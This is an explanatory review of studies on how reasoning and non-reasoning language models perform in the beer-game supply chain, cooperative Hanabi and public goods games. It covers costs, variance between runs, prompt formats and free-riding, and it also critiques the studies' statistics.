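GPT-5 mini's average cost was lower than the student teams' mean, but higher than the costs of seven of the eleven teams. The teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735. Four teams with very high costs pulled the mean far above the median. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, whose costs had reached 208,920.

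| Model | Mean cost, 20 weeks | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 891 | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 906 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 956 | 46% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation as a share of the mean. By this measure GPT-4o mini is the most reliable of the three models, but only because its mean cost is so high. In absolute terms, the costs of all three vary by about the same amount. The reasoning model, GPT-5 mini, therefore had much lower costs but was no more predictable. A GPT-5 mini game two standard deviations worse than average would cost about 3,950, while a GPT-4o mini game two standard deviations better than average would cost about 5,300.

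GPT-5 mini performed worse in longer games. When the game was 25% longer, at 25 weeks, its average cost was 83% higher, at 3,927, and its worst run cost 8,644.

These figures also allow a firmer estimate of how well chance could explain the cost differences that Jiang and colleagues found. The estimate assumes that, relative to their averages, the costs of R1 and GPT-5 varied as much as GPT-5 mini's, and those of V3 and GPT-4.1 as much as GPT-4o mini's. Without information sharing, R1's lead over V3 would then be more than six standard errors, and GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 only about 1.7.

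### How small differences grow

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within one game. The team defines a second effect, *agent bullwhip*, which concerns differences between runs in the same week. Let $\text{Var}_r(O_t^i)$ be the variance, across repeated runs $r$, of the order that stage $i$ places in week $t$, when customers buy the same amounts in every run. Two ratios describe how this variance grows:

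$$\Psi_i(t) = \frac{\text{Var}_r(O_t^i)}{\text{Var}_r(O_t^{i-1})} \qquad\qquad \Phi_i(t) = \frac{\text{Var}_r(O_{t+1}^i)}{\text{Var}_r(O_t^i)}$$

If $\Psi_i(t)$ is above 1, orders differ more between runs at stage $i$ than at the stage below it. If $\Phi_i(t)$ is above 1, orders at stage $i$ differ more between runs in week $t+1$ than in week $t$. Both kinds of growth appeared across 30 games with Qwen-3 4B. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also spread out as the weeks passed. An early order that is slightly off changes the stock and backlog shown in the next prompt, so the next decision starts from a different position.

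Outside the laboratory, demand varies too. The law of total variance splits the variance of an order into two parts, with $D$ standing for the whole path of customer demand:

$$\text{Var}(O_t^i) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(E[O_t^i \mid D]\big)}_{\text{due to demand}} + \underbrace{E_D\big[\text{Var}(O_t^i \mid D)\big]}_{\text{due to the model's own randomness}}$$

For example, a distributor in week 10 might have faced either quiet or busy demand, with equal probability. After quiet demand, the model orders 3 in half the runs and 5 in the rest. After busy demand, it orders 8 in half the runs and 12 in the rest. The average order is 4 after quiet demand and 10 after busy demand, and the variance of those two averages is 9. The variance between runs is 1 after quiet demand and 4 after busy demand, averaging 2.5. The total variance is therefore 11.5, and the 2.5, about a fifth of it, would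 remain even if customer demand were perfectly predictable.

To show why the second part grows up the chain, the team analysed a simplified supply chain in which each stage follows an order-up-to rule with a random error in its target. The target covers $\theta$ weeks of forecast demand, and the forecast gives a weight of $\lambda$ to the newest order from below. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ at every stage, the run-to-run variance at stage $k$ is at least

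$$2\sigma^2\left(1 + \Gamma + \dots + \Gamma^{k-1}\right), \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

The factor of 2 is there because each error affects two orders. If the target is one case too high this week and normal the next, the stage orders one case too many and then one too few. With $\theta = 3$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\Gamma$ is 2.6, and the lower bounds for the four stages are 2, 7.2, 20.7 and 55.9. The factory's orders are far less predictable than the retailer's, although all four stages make errors of the same size. Even if the forecast barely reacts to new orders, so that $\Gamma$ is close to 1, the errors still add up, and the bounds are roughly 2, 4, 6 and 8.

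### Why a majority vote did not help

A common remedy for random answers is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent answer. The team tried this with Qwen-3 4B, using 10 and then 100 samples per order. The orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme.

They conclude that the problem is the model's policy of overreacting to backlogs and neglecting goods in transit, and that more samples only repeat the same bad reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because demand was identical in every run, so a bad policy that always made the same choice would have produced the same game 30 times. The simplified supply chain doesn't explain the result either, because there a vote that removed three quarters of each stage's error variance would also remove three quarters of the factory's run-to-run variance.

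The vote must therefore have left a good deal of randomness in the individual decisions. This can happen when several orders are almost equally popular. Suppose in some position the model answers 8 in 36% of samples and 12 in 34%, with the rest scattered over other numbers. A vote over 100 samples would still pick 12 in nearly four runs out of ten. A 25-week game has 100 such votes, four a week, and one close vote early in the game is enough to make two runs diverge. Voting works better in mathematics, where all correct attempts give the same number and the problem doesn't change after the answer.

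### Training on the chain's cost, and limits on spending

Two other remedies did work. The more ambitious one was to train Qwen-3 4B on the game itself. The team used the same kind of group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1, except that each attempt was a whole game. A single model learned to play all four stages, with a reward based on the cost of the whole chain. Afterwards, a separate copy of the model played each stage using only local information.

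The simpler remedy requires no training. A program rejects any order that would take an agent's total spending above a fixed limit of twice the total customer demand.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Trained on the chain's cost | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

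Training lowered the average cost by 40% and the cost of the worst run by more than half. The limit lowered the average less but made the results about as consistent as training did. Adding the limit to the trained model improved the results only slightly further.

The result depended on the choice of reward. When the team trained each stage on its own cost instead, the chain did worse than with the untrained model, and extreme orders appeared in the later weeks. This fits the earlier suspicion that Jiang and colleagues' lone reasoning agents did harm because they were instructed to minimise their own costs.

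Whoever sets the spending limit has to know roughly how much customers will buy, and the team concedes that a limit is hard to choose when demand is uncertain. The limit also steadies some models less than others. In the 20-week game, it reduced GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%, but the coefficient of variation fell only from 42% to 39%.

### Better prompts and shared demand

The team also tested how much of the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini they could close without changing the model. In the first test, they reworded the goal from minimising "total costs" to minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. In the second, a central program sent every stage the amount customers had bought that week. In the third, the program also sent five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand fluctuated.

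| Mean cost, 20 weeks | Unaided | Reworded goal | Current demand | Demand history and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 3,956 | 4,383 | 2,171 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 2,620 | 1,765 | not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,758 | 1,559 | not given |
| Qwen (version unclear) | 728 | 1,236 | 678 | not given |

Given the demand history and the analysis, GPT-4o mini came within 2% of GPT-5 mini playing unaided. Much of the reasoning model's advantage may therefore come from analysing demand, which an ordinary program can do for a weaker model. The researchers say that the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone. They also found that telling agents about goods in transit brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This seems at odds with the results of Joo and colleagues, whose agents all saw their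 supply line and produced no bullwhip effect in normal weather.

The reworded goal raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 15%, although the paper calls its effect on advanced models negligible. GPT-5 mini's increase is only about two standard errors from no effect, if the spread stayed the same, and the evidence for its 18% gain from current demand is weaker still. The gains for GPT-4o mini are far too large to be chance. For GPT-4.1 mini, another non-reasoning model, the paper reports a 33% saving from the reworded goal, but the table lists the same starting cost as for GPT-4o mini, 7,093, which may be a copying error.

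None of these tests let GPT-4o mini work through the problem before answering. The printed prompt requires the reply to start with the order and forbids any text after it, so a non-reasoning model has to name a number immediately, while GPT-5 mini can reason before its visible reply. Jiang and colleagues prompted all their models for a chain of thought, and their reasoning teams' costs were only 12% to 35% lower than those of their non-reasoning teams. The 70% gap here probably includes the benefit of writing out steps as well as the benefit of reasoning training.

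### Why DeepSeek-R1 failed in one study and succeeded in the other

R1 teams had the lowest costs in the study by Jiang and colleagues. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, the R1 version DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke "basic ordering rules" in more than a quarter of cases. Long and colleagues describe the same failure rate more precisely in their earlier article, where R1-0528 "failed to generate their decision in the required format". R1 seems often to have given no order that the program could read, rather than a badly judged one.

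The prompts make this plausible. Jiang and colleagues allowed any amount of reasoning or explanation before a whole number in brackets at the end of the reply. The other prompt tells the model to start its reply with a JSON object (a small block of structured text) and write nothing after it, then shows an example of how the reply "should end". Only a reply containing nothing but the JSON object meets all these requirements, so a model that adds one sentence of explanation fails, however sensible its order. This fits R1's known weakness at structured output, but the problem isn't limited to reasoning models, since Microsoft's Phi-4 also failed in more than a quarter of cases.

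The model version may also matter. R1-0528 is an update of the original R1, and Jiang and colleagues don't say which release they used. The rules of the two games differ less. Unit costs are the same, but in the JSON prompt an order takes one week to reach the supplier instead of two. The shorter delay affects a chain's costs but seems unlikely to stop a model from writing a valid answer.

The two findings are compatible because Jiang and colleagues measured the quality of R1's orders but reported no rate of unreadable replies, while the other study reports the unreadable replies but no cost for R1. Running R1-0528 in the second simulation and having it put its answer in brackets at the end would show whether the answer format caused the unreadable replies.

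### Reruns, failed calls and a typhoon

Amar shows how much a rerun can change a result. After repairing some technical faults, Amar reran two of the three models' games in MANGO Arena, the four-company supply chain described earlier, with the same prompts, settings and customer demand. In some games, a fire stops production at the top of the chain. The table gives the bullwhip ratio (the variance of a company's orders divided by that of customer demand) in the two runs of GPT-6 Luna's games with a fire.

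| Demand sequence | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0, then 13.6 | 10.5, then 65.2 | 88.6, then 132.6 | 8.0, then 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3, then 8.5 | 5.9, then 36.6 | 6.9, then 113.4 | 6.6, then 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2, then 14.3 | 14.2, then 13.7 | 83.1, then 52.2 | 94.2, then 28.0 |

The retailer's ratio barely changes from run to run, while the supplier's changes by a factor of up to 17, as one would expect from agent bullwhip. This variation also overturned a conclusion about the fire, which made almost no difference to the amplification at Luna's factory in the first set of runs but multiplied it by about six in the second. In both sets, Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash always amplified demand more than a rule that repeats each incoming order, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than an order-up-to rule at every company.

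Three demand sequences are far too few for finer comparisons. If costs vary as much as GPT-5 mini's did, a study needs about 70 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in average cost.

In the first set of runs, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed because the reply hit a length limit. The simulation counted each failure as an order of zero, which would have made the model look more erratic than it was if left uncorrected. Amar tripled the limit, but seven requests still failed because DeepSeek used the whole limit on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. A non-reasoning model can't fail in quite this way. Decisions rarely broke the game's rules. DeepSeek and Luna each made one invalid decision and GLM 5.3 Flash made seven, nearly all of them orders that the company could not pay for.

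Joo and colleagues kept some of this randomness out of their experiment by reusing an agent's recorded answer whenever it faced a prompt identical to one it had already answered. Their supply chain has a port between the factory and an importer, who takes the distributor's place. On day 11 the agents learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. To measure the value of the warnings, the researchers compared each chain's expected cost with and without them. Because answers were reused, the games with and without a warning were identical until day 11.

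On average, the warnings raised the cost of all four models' chains, by 17 for GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 for GPT-6.2 Sol, 62 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 169 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The best simple rule, which added a small buffer at the importer only, saved about 8. Terra ordered roughly as much extra stock as a rule that covers the expected shortage, and the other three ordered about two to four times as much. Sonnet's cost rose the most, largely because its wholesaler kept drawing stock from an importer who could not get more. When the port closed after an update that raised the risk, the warnings tripled the importer's backlog.

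Costs rose on all ten demand paths for Opus and Sonnet, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They rose on only five of the ten for Terra and seven for Sol, and neither model's average change is significantly different from zero. Costs differed widely between models even without a typhoon. The gap between Sonnet's chain and Terra's was 70%, compared with 54% between V3 and R1 without information sharing.

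Joo and colleagues sampled each decision only once per demand path, so their error margins combine variance from demand with variance from the model. Running the model several times on each path would separate the two.

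## Cooperating with partial information in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees every hand except their own. The team shares one score, so an agent cannot gain at its partners' expense, as a lone reasoning agent seems to have done in the beer game. The difficulty comes from partial information, because each player has to work out its own cards from a few short clues and choose clues that let its partners do the same.

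The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a clue. A clue identifies every card of one colour or number in one partner's hand. Giving a clue uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card returns one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of three lives, and the third mistake ends the game. Otherwise play stops one round after the deck runs out.

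### What a clue conveys

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a position from the end of a five-player game. Player B has the last move and isn't certain what any of its four cards is. The green stack is at 2. Player A uses the team's last token to give the clue "green", which marks one of B's cards. B can see nine of the ten green cards: five in the discard pile, two on the stack and two in other players' hands. The marked card must be the tenth, a 3, so B plays it and scores.

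A had to foresee this. It could see the green 3 in B's hand, but it also had to check that B could see the other nine green cards. If the green 5 had still been in the deck, B would have had to decide whether its card was a 3 or a 5. Even then, B would have had some reason to think it was the 3, because a partner has little reason to use the last token on a card that can't be played.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) tested whether people's clues convey more than their literal content by calculating how often each play would fail if they didn't. For example, a player might know that a card is red or blue and not a 1, with the red stack at 1 and the blue stack at 3. Eight cards that the player can't see fit this description, and three of them are playable (a red 2 and two blue 4s), so the play should fail five times in eight.

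By this calculation, 31.4% of plays should have failed in 425 two-player games between people on the website hanab.live, but only 5.3% did. On the same turns, the card that was safest on a literal reading of the clues would have failed 15.6% of the time, so these players apparently did better by considering why their partner had chosen a clue. The site's community publishes conventions, and casual players probably rely on such signals less.

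### Seventeen models, the same shuffles

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models, each in a team with copies of itself. Most models played 40 games with each of the two main prompts, using the same ten shuffles at every team size from two to five. A team that lost its third life kept its points, although stricter scoring would give it zero.

Reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points, and non-reasoning models fewer than 10. The reasoning models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-3-mini. The non-reasoning models included DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3. Size is unlikely to explain the gap, since R1 and V3 are equally large and Grok-3-mini is presumably smaller than Grok-3.

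Some of the weaker models' mistakes had little to do with understanding their partners. Llama 4 Maverick took so many risks that its games typically ended after 20 to 25 turns, while most models averaged more than 60 with the simplest prompt. In one game, a model played a green 5 on a green stack of 2 and expected to earn three points, although the rules in the prompt required stacks to grow one card at a time.

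### Three prompts, and why one of them hurt

The simplest prompt, which Ramesh and colleagues call Watson, gives only the state of the game: the tokens, lives, stacks and discards, the other players' hands, and what each player has learned directly from clues. The second, Sherlock, adds deductions from the game program, which lists the colours and numbers each card could still have from its holder's point of view. It also includes strategic advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. The third, Mycroft, leaves out these deductions, so the model has to keep its own notes on what everyone knows, and it gets them back on its next turn.

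| Model | Trained to reason | Change in score, from bare state to supplied deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | +2.9 |
| o4-mini | yes | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 family | no | −2.4 |
| Grok-3 | no | −3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | −4.1 |

Among the non-reasoning models, only Mistral Medium 3 improved when given deductions, apparently because it had little prior knowledge of Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues think the others could not handle so many instructions at once. These models could generally follow a simple rule, such as always playing the safe move, but struggled when they also had to calculate probabilities. One of them had the information that it held the yellow 5 and that the yellow stack was at 2. Its output identified a 3 as the next card needed, but it still played the 5.

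The answer format is another possible explanation. With the bare state, the model writes its reasoning before its move, but in the printed replies to the second prompt, it rates every legal move before giving its reasons. The model with the yellow 5 had already rated that play 0.9 out of 1 when it began to explain. This order puts non-reasoning models at the same disadvantage as the beer-game prompt that made GPT-4o mini begin with its order. Ramesh and colleagues expect that putting the reasoning first would return GPT-4.1 and similar models to about their bare-state scores.

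It is also unclear whether the reasoning models improved because of the deductions. In a side experiment, Grok-3-mini played one five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with only the game state and 14.5 with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that included deductions. When the researchers removed the deductions, the average rose to 15.4. With the full second prompt, which asked for probabilities, it averaged 16.1. Differences of about a point could be due to chance over ten games, but these results give no evidence that the list of possibilities was useful by itself.

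All four reasoning models that were tested keeping their own notes scored lower on average than they did with the second prompt. The drop was about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one game, o4-mini correctly noted that three of its cards were not 2s. On its next turn it still held those cards, but its notes again listed 2 as a possibility for all of them. This resembles forgetting an order that is still on its way, except that here the model had the forgotten fact in front of it.

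### More players, other partners, and people

Scores tended to fall as teams grew. With the bare state, o3 was the best model in teams of two, three and four, but scored below R1 in teams of five. A larger team has more hands to keep track of, but the rules also leave it less room to discard. Two players start with 40 cards in the deck and can make at most 42 plays and discards before the game ends. Five players start with 30 and can make at most 35. A perfect score takes 25 plays, which leaves room for 17 discards with two players and 10 with five, and fewer discards mean fewer clues. Weaker reasoning about partners therefore can't explain all of the fall in scores.

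Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams, in which one Grok-3-mini played with one to four copies of o4-mini and each agent kept its own notes. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and mixed teams scored in between. In five-player teams, the one Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points while taking a fifth of the turns.

Programs trained specially for Hanabi often do much worse with unfamiliar partners, because they develop private conventions in training. Language models may avoid this by staying closer to the literal meaning of clues. Fukushima and colleagues found something similar in programs trained to read clues almost literally, whose plays failed 6.3% of the time with a copy as partner and 6.5% with a separately trained partner. They did not test language models. The mixed teams of language models paired only one stronger model with one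 weaker one, both reasoning models, so the result doesn't show how a reasoning model would do with non-reasoning partners.

The best language models averaged about 15 to 18 points, roughly the lower quartile of 80,699 games people logged on the website BoardGameGeek. Experienced players score about 18 to 23. The pairs on hanab.live averaged 20.3, counting points scored before a loss in lost games. The best specialised programs exceed 23 when they play with copies of themselves. R3D2, a specialised program for teams of any size, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. All 17 language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed these gaps.

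### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 on one benchmark and 14.2 on another

In two-player games with the bare state, R1 averaged 14.2 points, whereas *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.0. The *SPIN-Bench* prompt is unlikely to explain the lower score, since Grok-3-mini scored higher with that prompt than with the bare state. The 6.0 is also out of line with R1's other scores in *SPIN-Bench*, which were 16.0 with three players, 11.3 with four and 13.0 with five.

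Ramesh and colleagues blame an unstable procedure and point out that Yao and colleagues report neither the number of games nor the shuffles. The scores give a hint about the number of games, since nearly all the Hanabi averages in the table are multiples of 0.2, as they would be after five games. R1's 11.3 is not, but it fits a total of 34 points in three games. If R1 also played only three two-player games, its average of 6.0 means a total of 18 points, and two early losses would be enough to explain that.

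Unreadable replies may have contributed. Yao and colleagues allowed ten retries after an illegal move and counted the game as lost if they all failed. Ramesh and colleagues also found that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, but the researchers asked again or resumed the game from the last valid move. This difference would matter more for R1 than for most models because R1 is known to have trouble with structured output.

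### A benchmark where GPT-4.1 nearly matched R1

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng et al., 2025) found a much smaller advantage for reasoning models. Each model played 30 to 50 five-player games with a chain-of-thought prompt. On a 100-point scale, R1 averaged 30.0 and GPT-4.1 averaged 28.6. The difference is at most about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The reasoning models did better as a group, mainly because the older Llama models averaged less than 8.

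R1's average is only 7.5 when converted to the usual 25 points, although R1 was the best five-player model with the bare state in the other study. The length of the games probably explains much of this. Liang and colleagues report an average of 26 rounds for R1. A round must mean a single turn here, because 26 full circuits of the table would take more turns than a five-player game allows. Llama-4-Scout also averaged 26 rounds but scored only 5.1 out of 100. A limit on length is the most likely reason such different players stopped at the same point. In the first 26 turns, players have few old clues to remember and few discards to count, so reasoning models have less chance to pull ahead.

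The benchmark also tests how well players understand each other. The player giving a clue states the reason for it and predicts how the partner will interpret it, and the partner states how it interpreted the clue. Another language model scores how well these statements match. R1 scored higher than GPT-4.1 at reading a partner's intent (87.1 against 83.8) but lower at predicting how its own clues would be interpreted (68.3 against 72.5).

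Across the 14 models, reading intent correlated more strongly with the game score ($r = 0.76$) than predicting the partner's reading did ($r = 0.58$). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reading intent. But with only 14 models, a difference of this size could be due to chance. Understanding a clue is also not enough to play well. Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.7 for reading intent, close to GPT-4.1, but averaged only 7.2 in the game.

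### General reasoning or practice at Hanabi?

These results don't show whether a model needs general reasoning training to play well or could learn by practising the game. Ramesh and colleagues examined this question with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a non-reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. It initially averaged 4.8 points when given deductions. On the first turn of one game, its partner held two playable 1s. The model decided that pointing them out would be redundant because the partner could already see them, but the central rule of Hanabi is that players can't see their own cards.

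The researchers first trained the model to imitate replies by o3 and Grok-3-mini. It learned to point out 1s at the start of the game, but its average score rose by only about a fifth. They then went back to the original model and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 6,000 positions. The model made 16 attempts at each position, and the reward for each attempt was the rating o3 had given the chosen move. The average score rose to 12.3 when the model was given deductions, and from 1.7 to 8.3 when it kept its own notes. Both averages were within about three points of o4-mini's.

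When the prompt supplied deductions, the trained model beat GPT-4.1 by 52%. But GPT-4.1 did worse with this prompt, averaging about 8.1. The GPT-4.1 family scored 2.4 points higher on average when given only the game state, and against a score of around 10, the trained model's lead would be nearer 20%. The trained model also played only five games per team size, on different shuffles to keep its training data out of the test.

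Some of the training carried over to other tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, games won (two rounds of 200) | 61.0% and 60.5% | 73.0% and 71.5% |
| EventQA, questions about the order of events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| IFBench, following instructions | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the guessing game, ten agents each name a number without seeing the others' guesses, and learn only whether their sum is above or below a hidden target. The improvement is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in instruction following and mathematics after learning Hanabi are small enough to be noise. Before learning Hanabi, the model could barely play it, even though it could solve nearly half of the AIME problems.

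The model's rewards came from o3, a reasoning model, so it learned to choose the moves that o3 preferred rather than learning by playing. It learned them much as R1 learned mathematics, with room to reason at length. By the end it was writing about 5,000 tokens per turn, which makes it something close to a reasoning model for a single game. The imitation stage had made its replies shorter, which may be one reason imitation helped so little.

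Learning from play alone is slow. A conventional learning program played 64,000 games at each team size, about 1,600 times as many as the model's training data came from. It never averaged more than 8.8 points over any tenth of its training. The specialised programs that score about 24 needed tens of millions of games. General reasoning training gets a model to 13 points or more without specific practice at Hanabi and works for every team size, but it has not matched the specialised programs' scores.

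In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, which they class as a reasoning model, by having it play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a miniature Hanabi against or alongside itself. In the miniature Hanabi, the main reward was a point for every card the team played. The model then improved by 22.9% on a larger version of Hanabi that it had not practised. A version trained only on noughts and crosses also got better at miniature Hanabi, so some of the benefit seems to come from practice at taking turns in general. For the model trained on all three games, the average score on seven tests of mathematics and knowledge rose from 60.7 to 62.8, although its score on GPQA fell from 39.4 to 34.9.

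A fairer comparison of the two kinds of training would start with two copies of the same small non-reasoning model. One would get reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other an equal amount on Hanabi, with rewards based on the game's score instead of another model's ratings. Both would then play Hanabi with the same shuffled decks.

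## When an agent's own payoff and the group's come apart

Hanabi players share one score, but in the beer game an agent could cut its own costs at the supply chain's expense. A public goods game is built around this conflict between individual and group payoffs. Each player starts with some tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. The contributions are multiplied and split equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Economists call it free-riding when a player takes a share but contributes little or nothing.

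### What a contribution costs

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and multiplied contributions by 1.6. The payoff of agent $i$ is

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

where $e$ is the starting amount, $c_i$ is the agent's contribution, $\alpha$ is the multiplier and $N$ is the number of agents. With these numbers, each token an agent gives returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the giver and the same to each of the other six. The giver loses 0.77 and the group as a whole gains 0.6.

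| Who gives all 20 tokens | Payoff of a giver | Payoff of a free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 32.0 | – |
| Six of seven | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| One of seven | 4.6 | 24.6 |
| Nobody | – | 20.0 |

An agent earns 15.4 tokens more in that round by keeping everything than by giving everything, whatever the others do. But if all seven keep everything, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would each get if all gave everything.

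The game lasted 15 rounds, and at the start of each round the agents chose between two groups with separate projects. Only one group let its members reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had given. Every agent received 20 extra tokens, which members of that group could spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. If nobody punished anyone, each agent earned 52 tokens in a round when all gave everything and 40 when nobody gave anything.

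### Reasoning models gave less

Each model played with six copies of itself. Most played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort played only one because they were so expensive. The reasoning models were all from OpenAI.

| Model | Trained to reason | Tokens given | Share giving 5 or fewer | Payoff per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
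| GPT-4o mini | no | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

Every non-reasoning model gave more than every reasoning model. The prompt asked all of them to state their reasons before deciding, so the non-reasoning models could do some reasoning too. The two groups' payoffs overlapped, since GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, earned less than three of the five reasoning entries.

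Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment token destroys four, so the average payoff in the last column is 40, plus 0.6 for each token given, minus 4 for each punishment token. This explains why o3-mini earned less at higher effort even though it gave more. At high effort, its agents gained 7.5 tokens a round from contributions but lost 10.6 by punishing each other. The increase in giving runs against the idea that more reasoning means more free-riding, but the high-effort result comes from a single game, in which contributions swung up and down. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about half its tokens most of the time.

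People who played a similar game in an earlier experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Llama was the only model that gave as much, and every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o hardly punished and had the highest payoff, although it gave less than the other non-reasoning models.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the rules for Llama and o1-mini, running one game per variation. Llama gave most of its tokens in every variation. When they raised the multiplier to 2.5, which reduced an agent's loss from giving, o1-mini gave even less, only 1.4 tokens. When they described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%.

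### Matched pairs

The models in this comparison differ in more than reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) instead compared models from the same family, running each game 100 times. In their public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and give all or nothing to a shared project. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the four, so a player who gives 100 points gets 50 of them back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give 100 points to the other, who receives 200. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of 100 points to give away.

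| Without reasoning, then with | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 50%, then 42% | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then its Thinking version | 47%, then 30% | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 49%, then 28% | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off, then on | 41%, then 32% | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

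Reasoning models cooperated less than base models in all twelve comparisons. Three other games tested whether a model would give up some of its own payoff to punish someone who had behaved selfishly. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less in all three, but the results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed.

Only the Claude pair uses the same model in both conditions, and Claude's cooperation fell far less than GPT-4o's or Gemini's. Writing out the steps therefore seems to have had little effect on Claude's choices in the two games with a yes-or-no decision. But a chain of thought can make a model less generous even without reasoning training. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, and most of the drop had already appeared at five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer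 had a similar effect. In one trial, GPT-4o's steps ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned.

In another experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four, with every possible mix of the two. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. These figures seem to be how much more the whole group earned than it would have if every agent had kept all its points. The maximum gain is 4,000. If so, the GPT-4o agents contributed 98% of the time and the o1 agents 18.5%, close to o1's 20% in single rounds.

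In mixed groups, GPT-4o gave less over the rounds and o1 gave more. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total earnings. In groups with two of each model, 57.5% of the agents contributed at first, and the rate eventually fell below half.

### Whether free-riding is a mistake

Neither research team told the agents what to aim for. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out to see what the models would do on their own. Li and Shirado told the models that everything not in the rules was uncertain, including "preferable strategies". In a single round, a player always earns more by keeping the money. Judged by the agent's own payoff, o1 and R1 made better decisions than GPT-4o and V3, but judged by the group's payoff, they made worse ones.

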